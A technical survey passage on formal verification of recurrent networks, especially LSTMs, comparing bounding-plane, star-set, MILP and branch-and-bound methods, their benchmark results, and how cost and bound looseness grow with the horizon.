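Ryou and colleagues made the search for planes much faster in their verifier, Prover. To find a lower plane, Prover samples 100 points on the surface and solves a small linear program for the plane's three coefficients. The program minimizes the total gap at the sampled points while keeping the plane below all of them. The plane may still cut through the surface between these points, so Prover calculates the worst violation and lowers the plane by that amount. For σ(x)·y, the worst violation always lies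 on the edge of the box. For σ(x)·tanh(y), it may also lie inside, where setting both slopes to zero gives a fourth-degree equation in σ(x). The lowered plane is sound because the correction covers the whole box, not just the sampled points.

The plane closest to the surface need not give the best final bound, as the McCormick planes for i·g show. Substituting the lines for i and g turns one lower plane into −0.213x − 0.318 and the other into 1.029x − 0.360. Their minima over the range of x are −0.531 and −1.389, both poor bounds. But any weighted average of two valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, and weights of about 83 and 17 percent cancel x and give −0.318, the same value as the full linear program.

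Prover's slower mode uses this effect. It computes five candidate planes for each bound, all valid over the whole box, and mixes them with weights chosen by gradient descent to improve the final output bound as much as possible. On a two-layer LSTM with four steps and ε = 0.013, this mode proved 89 percent of images robust, and the single-plane mode proved 39 percent. In a comparison on ten images with seven steps, where only the first piece of the image could change, Prover averaged 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with mixing, while POPQORN averaged 2,160 seconds. Both Prover modes also proved robustness for larger ε than POPQORN did.

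Ryou and colleagues also measured how much it helps to keep linear relationships between variables. In single-plane mode, replacing the linear bounds on the squaring and the logarithm in their speech preprocessing with plain intervals lowered the share of recordings they could prove robust from 86 to 61 percent for quiet noise and from 70 to 20 percent for louder noise.

In November 2025, Lin and colleagues published DeepPrism, which fits the upper and lower planes together. The two planes and the four sides of the box form a truncated rectangular prism around the surface. Prisms with the same volume can differ in how steeply their ends tilt. DeepPrism minimizes a weighted sum of the prism's height at the centre, which determines its volume, and a measure of how far its corners deviate from that centre, which tracks its surface area. The results below show how many of 100 images were proved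 robust at ε = 0.012, with one pair of planes per product.

| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | Prover | DeepPrism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism took about a fifth longer than Prover on the smallest network. The gains in the table are large for a change in how the planes are chosen, but the sequences have only four or seven steps. On speech commands, the number proved rose only from 44 to 46 at the quietest noise level tested. The advantage also shrinks when both tools mix several planes, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the gradient descent weakens the effect of the initial choice. An engineer who already mixes planes can therefore expect a smaller gain from the prism method than the table shows.

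### Star sets for ReLU recurrent networks

Instead of computing a bound for one output at a time, a verifier can carry a description of all reachable states forward. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, do this for ReLU recurrent networks. A star set contains all vectors of the form

$$c+\alpha_1v_1+\dots+\alpha_mv_m$$

whose coefficients α satisfy a list of linear constraints. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes only c and the vectors v. Each new input adds its own coefficients and constraints, so the set retains the connection between the current state and earlier inputs.

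If the input z of a ReLU has a range [l, u] that crosses zero, a new coefficient y represents the output, with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These constraints form a triangle around the two linear pieces of the ReLU. With n hidden units, each step therefore adds at most n coefficients and 3n constraints for the hidden state.

On six speaker-recognition networks with horizons of 2 to 20 steps, this relaxed method proved 2,463 of 2,850 queries. RnnVerify, the invariant-based tool of Jacoby and colleagues, proved 2,191. But for a small network at 20 steps, an exact version of the star method found violations for 12 of 25 inputs, all of which RnnVerify had declared robust. Either one tool has an error or the two are checking different problems, so RnnVerify's total may include false proofs.

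*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies a related set representation to ReLU networks in a closed loop. The user limits the number of binary variables, and the method represents ReLUs exactly up to that limit and relaxes the rest. Raising the limit shrinks the computed set until it is exact. Neither method covers LSTMs, which Tran and colleagues left to future work. A curved gate would need tangent and chord constraints instead of the triangle used for ReLUs, and a product of gates would need bounding planes.

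### "Safe", "unknown" and false proofs

A "safe" verdict from an enclosure holds for the original LSTM, but a failed proof leaves open whether the LSTM is safe. In the two-step example, the bound $h_2\ge -0.409$ proves the specification h ≥ −0.45. It does not prove h ≥ −0.3, although this also holds, since the true minimum is −0.181. The correct answer is then "unknown". Any violation the linear program returns may be spurious. The relaxation error also grows from step to step.

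These guarantees require a true enclosure. If a gate is instead replaced with a similar but simpler function, a proof about the simplified network may not hold for the LSTM. For example, a common "hard" sigmoid equals 0.2z + 0.5 for z between −2.5 and 2.5 and is 0 or 1 outside that range. If it replaces all the sigmoids in the one-unit network, the largest hidden state at step 1 is 0.417. An exact solver would then report that the specification h ≤ 0.42 holds, even though the real network reaches 0.428.

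Adding the approximation error to the constraints removes the false proof. The hard sigmoid s(z) differs from the true sigmoid σ(z) by at most 0.076, so every gate value satisfies s(z) − 0.076 ≤ σ(z) ≤ s(z) + 0.076. Replacing the equation σ(z) = s(z) with these two inequalities makes the constraints allow the real run again. However, the inequalities leave a band 0.152 wide around every gate, which may be too loose for a useful proof. Approximating the sigmoid with more linear pieces narrows the band.

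Linear bounds on a gate may not hold for every input if they are built from sampled ranges. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the ranges of values inside ReLU feed-forward networks from random inputs. These ranges are narrower than ranges computed to cover every input, so they give tighter linear bounds, but a rare input can produce values outside them. The method therefore guarantees its bounds only with a chosen probability and for a chosen share of inputs.

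Rounding can have the same effect on a much smaller scale. LeCates and Wu point out that Luna, like other leading tools, uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its bounds are sound only up to rounding errors. A proof with a margin of 0.01 is unlikely to depend on these errors, but one with a margin of 10⁻⁷ might. Rounding every bound outwards, as iSAT does, keeps the bounds sound despite these errors.

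## Splitting into cases to regain precision

Relaxations are loosest where a gate or a product ranges over a wide interval. Splitting that interval into pieces and bounding each piece separately gives tighter constraints, and the specification holds if it holds in every piece. A mixed-integer linear program contains all the cases from the start and uses 0/1 variables to choose among them. A branch-and-bound verifier starts with a single case and splits further only where its bounds are too weak to prove the specification.

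### Binary variables that select a linear piece

Linear constraints all apply at once, so MILP has no direct way to write "or". Instead, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* explains, an integer that can be 0 or 1 simulates it. The ReLU constraints given earlier, known as the "big-M" encoding, work this way. For an input z between l < 0 and u > 0 and an output y, they are

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,d,\qquad y\le z-l(1-d),\qquad d\in\{0,1\}.$$

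If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU has only one piece and needs no binary variable.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares this encoding with a version that replaces both u and −l with the larger of the two. Both are exact when d is 0 or 1. But MILP solvers usually begin by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, and the second version is then looser, so the solver has more cases to search. For l = −1, u = 3 and z = 0, the second version allows y to reach 1.5, while the first allows only 0.75.

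A sigmoid has no exact linear pieces, so the encoding needs an error band. Suppose the engineer cuts the range of the pre-activation z into s segments at the points $t_0<t_1<\dots<t_s$ and approximates the curve in segment j by the line $m_jz+b_j$. If no line is off by more than E, these constraints enclose the gate value y:

$$\sum_j d_j=1,\quad z=\sum_j z_j,\quad t_{j-1}d_j\le z_j\le t_jd_j,\quad y=\sum_j(m_jz_j+b_jd_j)+e,\quad |e|\le E.$$

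Exactly one binary $d_j$ equals 1. Its $z_j$ equals z, all the others are zero, and y lies within E of the chosen line.

If each line meets the curve at both ends of its segment, the error for a segment of width w is at most 0.012w² for a sigmoid and 0.096w² for a hyperbolic tangent. Eight equal segments between −4 and 4 therefore keep the error for a sigmoid within 0.012. A hyperbolic tangent needs nearly three times as many segments for the same accuracy.

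*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) uses a similar construction for networks other than LSTMs. It writes each piecewise linear function as a weighted sum of ReLUs and adds one bounded error variable per unit. Any ReLU verifier that accepts these variables can then handle the network.

A product of two continuous variables stays nonlinear even when every gate has a fixed segment, but the engineer can cut the range of one factor and apply the McCormick planes in each piece. Since the gap at the centre is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, cutting one range into s equal pieces divides the gap by s. For i·g in the one-unit network, cutting the range of i into four pieces reduces the gap from 0.290 to about 0.073.

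In an LSTM, these cuts need no extra binaries. Each of the three products has a sigmoid gate as a factor, and placing the gate's pre-activation in a segment also confines the gate to a smaller range. Only the five curved functions per unit and step then need binaries, which gives

$$5\,n\,k\,s$$

binaries for n units, k steps and s segments. Cutting the products separately would raise this to 8nks. With 32 units, ten steps and eight segments, the program has 12,800 binaries, while a ReLU recurrent network of the same size has at most 320. Narrow input sets help, since many pre-activations then stay within one or two segments and the encoding can omit the rest.

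Unlike the ReLU encoding, this encoding is a relaxation, so a solution may not match anything the real network does. The engineer then has to test the solution's input on the network or use more segments.

### Splitting only where the bounds fail

Branch and bound starts with the linear bounds on the whole problem. If they prove the specification, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it splits one neuron's range in two and computes new bounds for each half. It discards each half whose bounds prove the specification and keeps splitting the others until none remain or time runs out.

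For example, take the specification h ≥ −0.2 at step 1 of the one-unit network. The lines and McCormick planes gave only h ≥ −0.225, which is too weak to prove it. The candidate's pre-activation is x, and the verifier splits its range at zero. When x ≥ 0, h is never negative. When x ≤ 0, new lines and planes over the smaller ranges give c ≥ −0.211 and h ≥ −0.152. Both halves satisfy the specification, so it holds for the whole range.

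With ReLUs, splitting must end, since each ReLU needs at most one split. A curved gate never becomes exactly linear, but its bounds keep tightening as the pieces shrink. If the specification holds with some margin, enough splits will therefore prove it in exact arithmetic. However, the number of cases can double with every level of splitting, so the proof may require too many cases to be practical.

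*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended this method to LSTMs and other networks with curved functions and products. The extended method, GenBaB, is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN and handles many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

Choosing what to split is harder in an LSTM because one variable can feed several nonlinear operations. The cell state $c_t$, for example, enters both a hyperbolic tangent and a product with the next forget gate, so splitting its range tightens both relaxations. GenBaB therefore splits the variables that feed into nonlinear operations and counts how each split affects every operation that uses the variable.

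Computing full bounds for every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates each split's benefit. During the first attempt, it stores linear bounds on each candidate variable in terms of the network's inputs. To score a split, it recomputes the bounds on the operations directly affected, then uses the stored bounds instead of working back through the network to the inputs. After choosing a split, it leaves the ranges of all other variables unchanged, which saves time but loses some precision.

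### Where to cut a curved gate

Zero is the natural place to split a ReLU, but for a curved gate the best point depends on the range. Shi and colleagues choose the point p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides:

$$\int_l^p\bigl(\text{upper}_1(z)-\text{lower}_1(z)\bigr)\,dz+\int_p^u\bigl(\text{upper}_2(z)-\text{lower}_2(z)\bigr)\,dz.$$

The table works this out for a hyperbolic tangent whose input lies between −0.2 and 3.

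| Split point | Total area between the lines |
| --- | --- |
| none | 1.56 |
| 0 | 1.22 |
| 1.4 (the middle) | 0.37 |
| about 1.05 (the best) | 0.29 |

Cutting at zero helps little here because it leaves almost all of the bend in one piece. Cutting at the midpoint is much better and comes close to the best point.

GenBaB computes good split points in advance for ranges between −5 and 5 and stores them in a table. This took 761 seconds for an LSTM, but it only has to be done once per network. If the table has no valid entry for a range, GenBaB splits the range in the middle.

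The choice of neuron seems to matter more than the split point. On a feed-forward sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 28 of 100 hard cases without splitting. Splitting in the middle raised this to 34 with an older scoring rule for choosing neurons and to 57 with the new one. Optimizing the split points then proved one more case. Optimizing them helped equally little on the matching tanh network, but helped more on some networks with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on LSTMs.

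### Better bounds gained more than splitting

The LSTM experiments used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each image became a sequence of four or seven pieces, and each proof had a limit of 300 seconds. The baseline was Prover, the specialized LSTM verifier of Ryou and colleagues. The table shows how many of 100 images were proved robust.

| LSTM | Prover | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | With splitting | Upper limit from attacks |
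| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The CIFAR-10 figures look poor partly because Shi and colleagues had removed the images that simple bounds could prove and those for which an attack found a violation. Even so, splitting added only two to five proofs per network. On the MNIST network, the better bounds in α,β-CROWN had already added 19 proofs. α,β-CROWN computes these bounds by taking a weighted mix of the McCormick planes for each product and tuning the weights to improve the final result. Splitting helped far more on four vision transformers, another type of image network, where it raised the total number of proofs from 22 to 242.

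It's hard to tell how much the best tools have improved on LSTMs since then, because the main competition has no LSTM benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 scored benchmark sets, none of which contains a recurrent network. Three of the competing tools, α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT, are nevertheless listed as supporting recurrent networks.

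Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe none of the competition's 30 benchmark sets as recurrent, though they had not yet received descriptions of four new sets. The closest in subject is a set of networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings over time, but these are convolutional networks, which read the whole time window at once. α,β-CROWN won again, and the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. That ranking is only indirect evidence about LSTMs, because their errors build up through repeated gate products.

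### Choosing splits by attribution scores

Lin and Hong designed their 2026 method specifically for recurrent networks. They start with the bounds of POPQORN, the verifier of Ko and colleagues. If these fail, they compute an attribution score for each hidden neuron at each step, which estimates how strongly the neuron affects the score of the correct class. They then split the five highest-scoring neurons whose pre-activation range still crosses zero, from the earliest step to the latest. Unlike GenBaB, their method recomputes the ranges at all later steps after each split, so an early split can tighten the rest of the sequence.

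For LSTMs, they split each gate's range at the point that minimizes the area between the bounding lines, as Shi and colleagues do, but they consider only ranges that cross zero. This rule makes sense for ReLUs, but it would never split a hyperbolic tangent between 0.1 and 3, which also has a wide gap between its bounding lines.

The LSTM test used the first 50 MNIST samples for each combination of width and sequence length. Lin and Hong raised the allowed perturbation ε from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the plain bounds first failed, then tried splitting at that ε. The table gives the number of samples that splitting recovered, out of those for which the plain bounds had failed.

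| Steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Across all widths, splitting recovered 64 percent of the failed samples at two steps but only 21 percent at seven. Lin and Hong explain that each further step adds gate relaxations, so a single split removes a smaller share of the total error. They suggest that the counts are lower in the widest network for a similar reason, because four units offer too few candidates to find a split that matters.

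The counts also make the gains look larger than they are. A sample counts as "recovered" if splitting proved it at the first ε where plain bounds failed, which is only 0.001 above the last ε that plain bounds had proved. The table does not show how much further splitting could raise ε.

Lin and Hong also tested plain recurrent networks on longer sequences and found the same decline. With 16 tanh units on CIFAR-10, splitting recovered 35 of 50 samples at eight steps and 16 of 50 at 32 steps. Splitting always took longer than using the plain bounds alone, and most of the extra time was spent verifying the new cases rather than computing attribution scores.

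They acknowledge that 50 samples may not represent the full test set and that the scores depend partly on random draws. They allowed at most 31 refinements per configuration, so a larger splitting budget might recover more samples. They also report no test with randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much the attribution scores contribute.

### Choosing a solver

No experiment described here compares interval SMT, MILP and branch and bound on the same LSTMs, so the advice in the table is based partly on the number of constraints and on results for other networks.

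| Method | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval SMT | a few units and steps, small safety margins, or an environment with curved equations | the search grows quickly with the number of free inputs |
| MILP | small networks combined with on/off decisions or a piecewise-linear environment | many binaries, and solutions that may be spurious |
| Linear bounds with splitting | proofs for tens of units over short sequences | a failed proof usually gives no counterexample |

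If the engineer expects a violation, a direct search for bad inputs should come before any of these. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, runs a gradient-based attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. In the regular track, its attack found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The lack of splitting does not explain this whole difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

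If the attack finds nothing, linear bounds make sense as the next step at almost any size, since they are quick to compute and may already give a proof. For an LSTM with 32 units and up to about seven steps, it makes sense to tune the bounds before splitting, because splitting added little in the experiments of Shi and colleagues. At longer horizons, a small amount of splitting is unlikely to produce a proof if the bounds fail by a wide margin.

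With around four units and a few steps, interval SMT is a realistic alternative. It keeps the gates exact, which helps when the true margin is smaller than the error of the linear bounds. MILP makes more sense if the rest of the problem already needs binary variables, as in the closed-loop checks of Hosseini and Lomuscio. However, their networks use ReLUs, and even an LSTM with four units, ten steps and eight segments would need 1,600 binary variables for its gates.

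Splitting can be simpler in a closed loop such as the pendulum problem, where only the initial angle and angular velocity are free. The verifier can divide those two ranges instead of the ranges of individual gates. Cutting each range into 32 pieces gives 1,024 cases at any horizon, although the bounds within each case still loosen as the horizon grows.

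## How cost and error grow with the horizon

A check that works at five steps can fail at ten because the formula grows too large, the solver has too many cases to rule out, or the bounds become too loose to prove anything. These problems have different causes and remedies. Splitting more gates won't help much if most of the formula is repetition, and making the formula more compact won't tighten a loose bound.

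### Size: repeating earlier steps or sharing the state

In a closed loop, the network acts at every step, and each action depends on all observations so far. Akintunde and colleagues build a new feed-forward network for every action of their pendulum controller, a ReLU recurrent network with 16 hidden units. The network for step 1 takes one observation, the network for step 2 takes two, and so on, so by step 8 the formula computes the first hidden state eight times.

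An observation that arrives at step 5 has to pass through four earlier layers before the network uses it. Akintunde and colleagues compare two ways of passing it along. With "input on start", the first layer multiplies all observations by the input weights, and later layers carry the results forward. Each observation not yet used takes up 16 values per layer, one for each hidden unit. With "input on demand", the layers carry the raw observation, which here is only an angle and an angular velocity, and multiply it by the weights at the step that uses it. In both versions, the carried values must bypass the ReLU, which would otherwise set negative values to zero.

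The table shows the number of variables in the formula. The last column is an estimate for an encoding that computes each hidden state only once. It assumes that every step adds as many variables as step 1.

| Steps | Input on start | Input on demand | Shared state (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 544 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 1,086 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 2,170 |

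Both published columns grow with the cube of the horizon. Taking differences between successive counts three times gives a constant, 64 for input on start and 12 for input on demand, which means the growth is cubic. Repeated unrolling causes this growth. The network for step t has about t layers, and each layer carries up to t observations, which gives about t² values. Adding these up over k steps gives a multiple of k³. Extending the two cubics to 20 steps gives about 115,000 and 34,000 variables, compared with 5,400 for a shared state.

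Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) removed this repetition in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. Their "recursive" MILP keeps one set of variables for the hidden state at each step and defines the next hidden state from it. Hosseini and colleagues later proved that, with this encoding, the number of variables grows at most in proportion to k + 1.

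The LSTM encoding described earlier reuses each step's state in the next step, so a 32-unit network needs 8,320 variables for 20 steps. Recomputing the whole history for every step would take 87,360 variables, even without any waiting inputs.

### Search: how many cases the solver has to rule out

The number of variables is a poor predictor of solving time. At step 8, input on demand had a little less than half as many variables as input on start, but the solver took about 0.7 seconds with input on demand and 240 to 693 seconds with input on start. Input on demand was always faster from step 4 onwards. Akintunde and colleagues write that it was faster in all cases, but their timings show a few exceptions at steps 2 and 3.

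Hosseini and colleagues ran three methods on the same problem, which shows more clearly how search time grows. A ReLU recurrent network with two layers of 32 units controls a simulated lunar lander in wind. The property is that the magnitude of the lander's angle is below a limit after exactly k steps. The table gives the range of solving times, in seconds, over three limits (π/30, π/20 and π/10). Each run had a timeout of 10,000 seconds.

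| Steps | 2019 unrolling | 2023 recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Sharing the hidden state made the check about 100 times faster at step 5. The 2019 method copies the same ReLUs many times, and each copy can add its own binary variable. The copies always have the same value in a real run, but the solver has to deduce this.

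For the last column, the program also uses bounds in two ways. It first computes a range for every variable, one step after another, and skips the MILP if these ranges settle the property. The ranges were enough for every check at steps 1 and 2, and for the π/30 limit at step 3. The step 3 result is puzzling because any range that proves the angle is below π/30 also proves it is below the two looser limits, yet the program still needed the MILP for those.

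If the ranges do not settle whether the property holds, the program uses them to remove the binary variable of every ReLU whose input cannot change sign. Hosseini and colleagues call this "adaptive splitting". In their small example, one ReLU receives x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The sum is never negative, so the program replaces the ReLU with the sum. Removing a binary variable can halve the number of combinations, and computing the ranges takes little time.

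Hosseini and colleagues describe the speedup from adding bounds as about tenfold at longer horizons, but their figures show a factor of only 3.5 to 4 at step 10. More importantly, the bounds slow the growth in solving time. Between steps 5 and 10, each extra step multiplied the plain recursive MILP's solving time by 1.8 to 1.9, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 for the version with bounds. If these rates continued, the plain version would complete step 12 or 13 within the time limit, and the version with bounds would complete step 16 or 17, about four steps more.

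Growth by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 is still exponential but far below the worst case. The controller has 64 ReLUs per step, so each step could multiply the number of on/off combinations by 2⁶⁴. The solver skips nearly all of them because the bounds it computes rule out large groups at once.

Larger networks also take longer to search. In a separate test, Hosseini and colleagues searched up to 20 steps to check whether a pendulum always reaches an upright position. With ten ReLU units in one layer, all four searches finished within 183 seconds. With 20 units, they took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. With two layers of ten units, one search took 8,626 seconds and the other three ran out of time. Range propagation alone settled none of these cases.

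Longer horizons do not always take more time to check. For the loosest limit in the test by Akintunde and colleagues, input on demand took 32 seconds at step 7 but 0.7 seconds at step 8, probably because a violation exists at step 8. A solver can stop at the first violation it finds, but it has to rule out every case to prove safety. Difficulty also depends on the kind of property. In the iSAT3 tests of Scheibler and colleagues, the property that needed backward reasoning was much harder to check.

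### What an LSTM adds to each step

All the timings in the tables above are for ReLU networks. An LSTM with the same two layers of 32 units has 320 curved functions and 192 products of variables per step, compared with 64 ReLUs. If a MILP divides each curve into eight segments, it needs up to 2,560 binary variables per step. The lunar lander's controller needs at most 640 for all ten steps, so the LSTM could exceed that total in one step.

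Pre-activation ranges can remove binary variables from an LSTM as well, but they help less because a gate confined to one segment still has an error band. The ranges also tend to widen over time, so later gates cover more segments and keep more of their binary variables.

Sharing the state, computing ranges first, and using those ranges to shrink the search should carry over to LSTMs, but the ten-step horizon probably will not.

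### Looseness: errors that return through the memory

Bounds can widen even when the true values stay the same. The worked example of Hosseini and colleagues is a ReLU network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a single memory value z:

$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{t-1}+y_1-y_2).$$

Because y₁ never exceeds y₂, a memory z that starts at zero stays at zero. Interval arithmetic doesn't track this relationship. It combines the largest y₁, which is 1, with the smallest y₂, which is 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. It therefore proves z ≤ 2 at step 2 but returns "unknown" at step 3, while an exact MILP proves the property at both steps.

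The bound in this example gains a new error at each step, and the memory preserves all the old ones. An LSTM also carries old errors forward, but it changes their size. Consider two runs of a single LSTM unit with the same inputs, whose cell states differ by $e_c$ and whose hidden states differ by $e_h$. The forget gate scales the difference in c. The difference in h changes the pre-activations of the three gates and the candidate at the next step, through the recurrent weights $u_f$, $u_i$, $u_o$ and $u_g$. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 1/4 and that of a hyperbolic tangent at most 1, so after one step

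$$e_c'\le F\,e_c+\alpha\,e_h,\qquad \alpha=\tfrac14|u_f|\,C+\tfrac14|u_i|\,G+|u_g|\,I,$$

$$e_h'\le O\,e_c'+\tfrac14|u_o|\tanh(C)\,e_h.$$

F, I and O are the largest values of the forget, input and output gates, and G and C are the largest magnitudes of the candidate and the cell state. The first term of α, for example, comes from a change in the forget gate multiplying the previous cell state, whose magnitude is at most C.

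Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, prove the same relationship for LSTM layers of any width. They replace the absolute weights with matrix norms, which measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector, and collect the result in a two-by-two matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}F&\alpha\\ OF&\;O\alpha+\tfrac14\tanh(C)\,\lVert U_o\rVert\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. If λ is below 1, the difference between two runs with the same inputs shrinks toward zero, and each step eventually multiplies it by about λ or less.

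The same factor, λ, gives a rough model of how relaxation errors build up. Suppose each step multiplies the old error by λ and adds a new error of 0.01. With λ = 0.9, the total never exceeds 0.1. After 20 steps, it reaches 0.2 with λ = 1 and about 3.4 with λ = 1.25. An error of 3.4 makes the bound useless, because the hidden state always lies between −1 and 1.

Real relaxations can accumulate more error than this model predicts because the error added at each step is not constant. The gap in the McCormick relaxation is proportional to the width of each factor's range, so a loose range for the cell state also loosens the bounds on the next product. Bounds can also widen when a verifier loses relationships between variables, as in the example with z, even though the network damps differences.

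### The one-unit network with a long and a short memory

In the one-unit network from earlier, λ depends strongly on the forget gate. Only the candidate depends on the previous hidden state, with a weight of 1, so λ equals F + O·I. The forget gate is always 0.881, which gives λ = 0.881 + 0.731 × 0.881 ≈ 1.52. Changing the forget gate's bias from 2 to −1 lowers the gate to 0.269 and λ to 0.91.

A λ above 1 does not prove that differences grow, because λ combines the worst cases of all gates, but in this network they can. When every input is zero, each step multiplies a cell state near zero by about 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.731 ≈ 1.25. A cell state starting at 0.01 climbs towards 2.6, and one starting at −0.01 falls towards −2.6. With the smaller forget gate, the factor is 0.63 and both return to zero.

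The next table compares the network's lowest reachable cell state with the lower bound from interval arithmetic, for inputs between −1 and 1. A higher cell state at one step always leads to a higher one at the next, so minimizing one step at a time gives the true minimum.

| Step | Forget gate 0.881: true minimum | Interval bound | Forget gate 0.269: true minimum | Interval bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
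| 1 | −0.13 | −0.67 | −0.13 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −0.97 |
| 5 | −0.66 | −3.13 | −0.21 | −1.10 |
| 10 | −1.36 | −4.92 | −0.21 | −1.11 |

With the small forget gate, the bound is too low by about 0.9 at step 5 and by no more than that at step 10. With the large one, the gap grows from 0.5 at step 1 to 3.6 at step 10. Part of this widening comes from the network itself, because its longer memory lets it accumulate a lower cell state. No verifier can remove that part, but better bounds can reduce the rest.

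Precision matters most at the early steps because their errors carry through every later step. Lin and Hong therefore split early neurons first.

### Stability conditions and long memory

Control engineers developed conditions of this kind to make LSTM models behave predictably, and Bonassi and colleagues published an early one. The conditions come in two strengths, and only the stronger one limits the difference between runs. The simplest, from *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, is

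$$F+I\,\lVert U_g\rVert_\infty<1,$$

where the norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in a row of $U_g$. It guarantees that bounded inputs keep the state bounded. It does not guarantee that two runs with the same inputs come together, because it leaves out how a change in h alters the gates. The matrix of Yoshihara and colleagues includes that effect, and λ < 1 gives the stronger property, called incremental stability. For stacked LSTMs, *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) shows that it is enough for every layer to meet an incremental stability condition of its own.

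The limits F, I, O, G and C affect each other. A smaller bound on the hidden state gives smaller bounds on the gates, which give a still smaller bound on the hidden state. Yoshihara and colleagues repeat this calculation and obtain a lower λ each time. On 20 LSTMs with random weights, 20 rounds reduced λ by 32 percent on average and brought it below 1 for every network. The repetition helped much less on LSTMs trained to predict the water level in a pair of tanks.

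Their formula for the largest gate value also never goes below 0.5. For the one-unit network with the small forget gate, it would give λ = 1.14, which would not show that the network is stable. The inequalities hold for any valid upper limit on each gate, so an engineer can use the tighter ranges the verifier has already computed.

Yoshihara and colleagues also add a penalty during training that pushes λ below a chosen value. On the tank problem, a stronger penalty made the network recover faster from a disturbance but predict less accurately. They did not test whether such networks are easier to verify, but the error model above suggests they should be, at least at longer horizons.

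This approach is hard to apply to tasks that need a long memory. If F = 0.99 and the output gate does not take the previous hidden state as input, the condition λ < 1 becomes Oα < 0.01, so the hidden state can have almost no influence on the next step. Yoshihara and colleagues expect both the accuracy of the trained network and the quality of their estimates to suffer on such tasks.

Some other recurrent designs avoid part of the conflict. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) studies Mamba-type networks. In their version, each state value is a weighted average of the old value and new content, so a state that keeps 99 percent of its old value takes in only 1 percent of the new. Errors in the new content shrink by the same factor, and Humphries and Midgley prove a bound on the effect of changed inputs that holds at every sequence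 length. The closest earlier bound grows linearly with sequence length unless the rate of forgetting has a positive minimum. This argument does not apply to an LSTM, because its forget and input gates are separate and can both be close to 1. A bound that stops growing can also be far too loose. In their experiments, the bounds were more than 100,000 times larger than the changes that attacks produced.

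### Choosing k one step at a time

It is hard to predict from the weights alone whether growth in cost or in error will end a check. Raising the horizon k one step at a time avoids guessing, and most of the work at one horizon remains useful at the next.

1. Choose a target horizon and a total time budget.
2. At each k, compute the ranges for the new step and try to prove the property from bounds alone. Run the slower solver only if this fails.
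3. If the verdict is "safe", add the equations for one more step and keep the ranges for all earlier steps.
4. Record the solving time, the number of variables and binaries, and the width of the bounds on the output and the cell state.

The earlier ranges remain valid because the state at step t depends only on the inputs up to step t. For an "always" property, the new query needs to check only the newest step for a violation, and the solver may assume that the earlier steps are safe. For a property of the state after exactly k steps, a proof at k − 1 does not reduce the search in this way, but the ranges still carry over. The engineer must discard any ranges that the solver narrowed by working backwards from an assumed violation, along with any clauses learned from those ranges, because they hold only for the old query.

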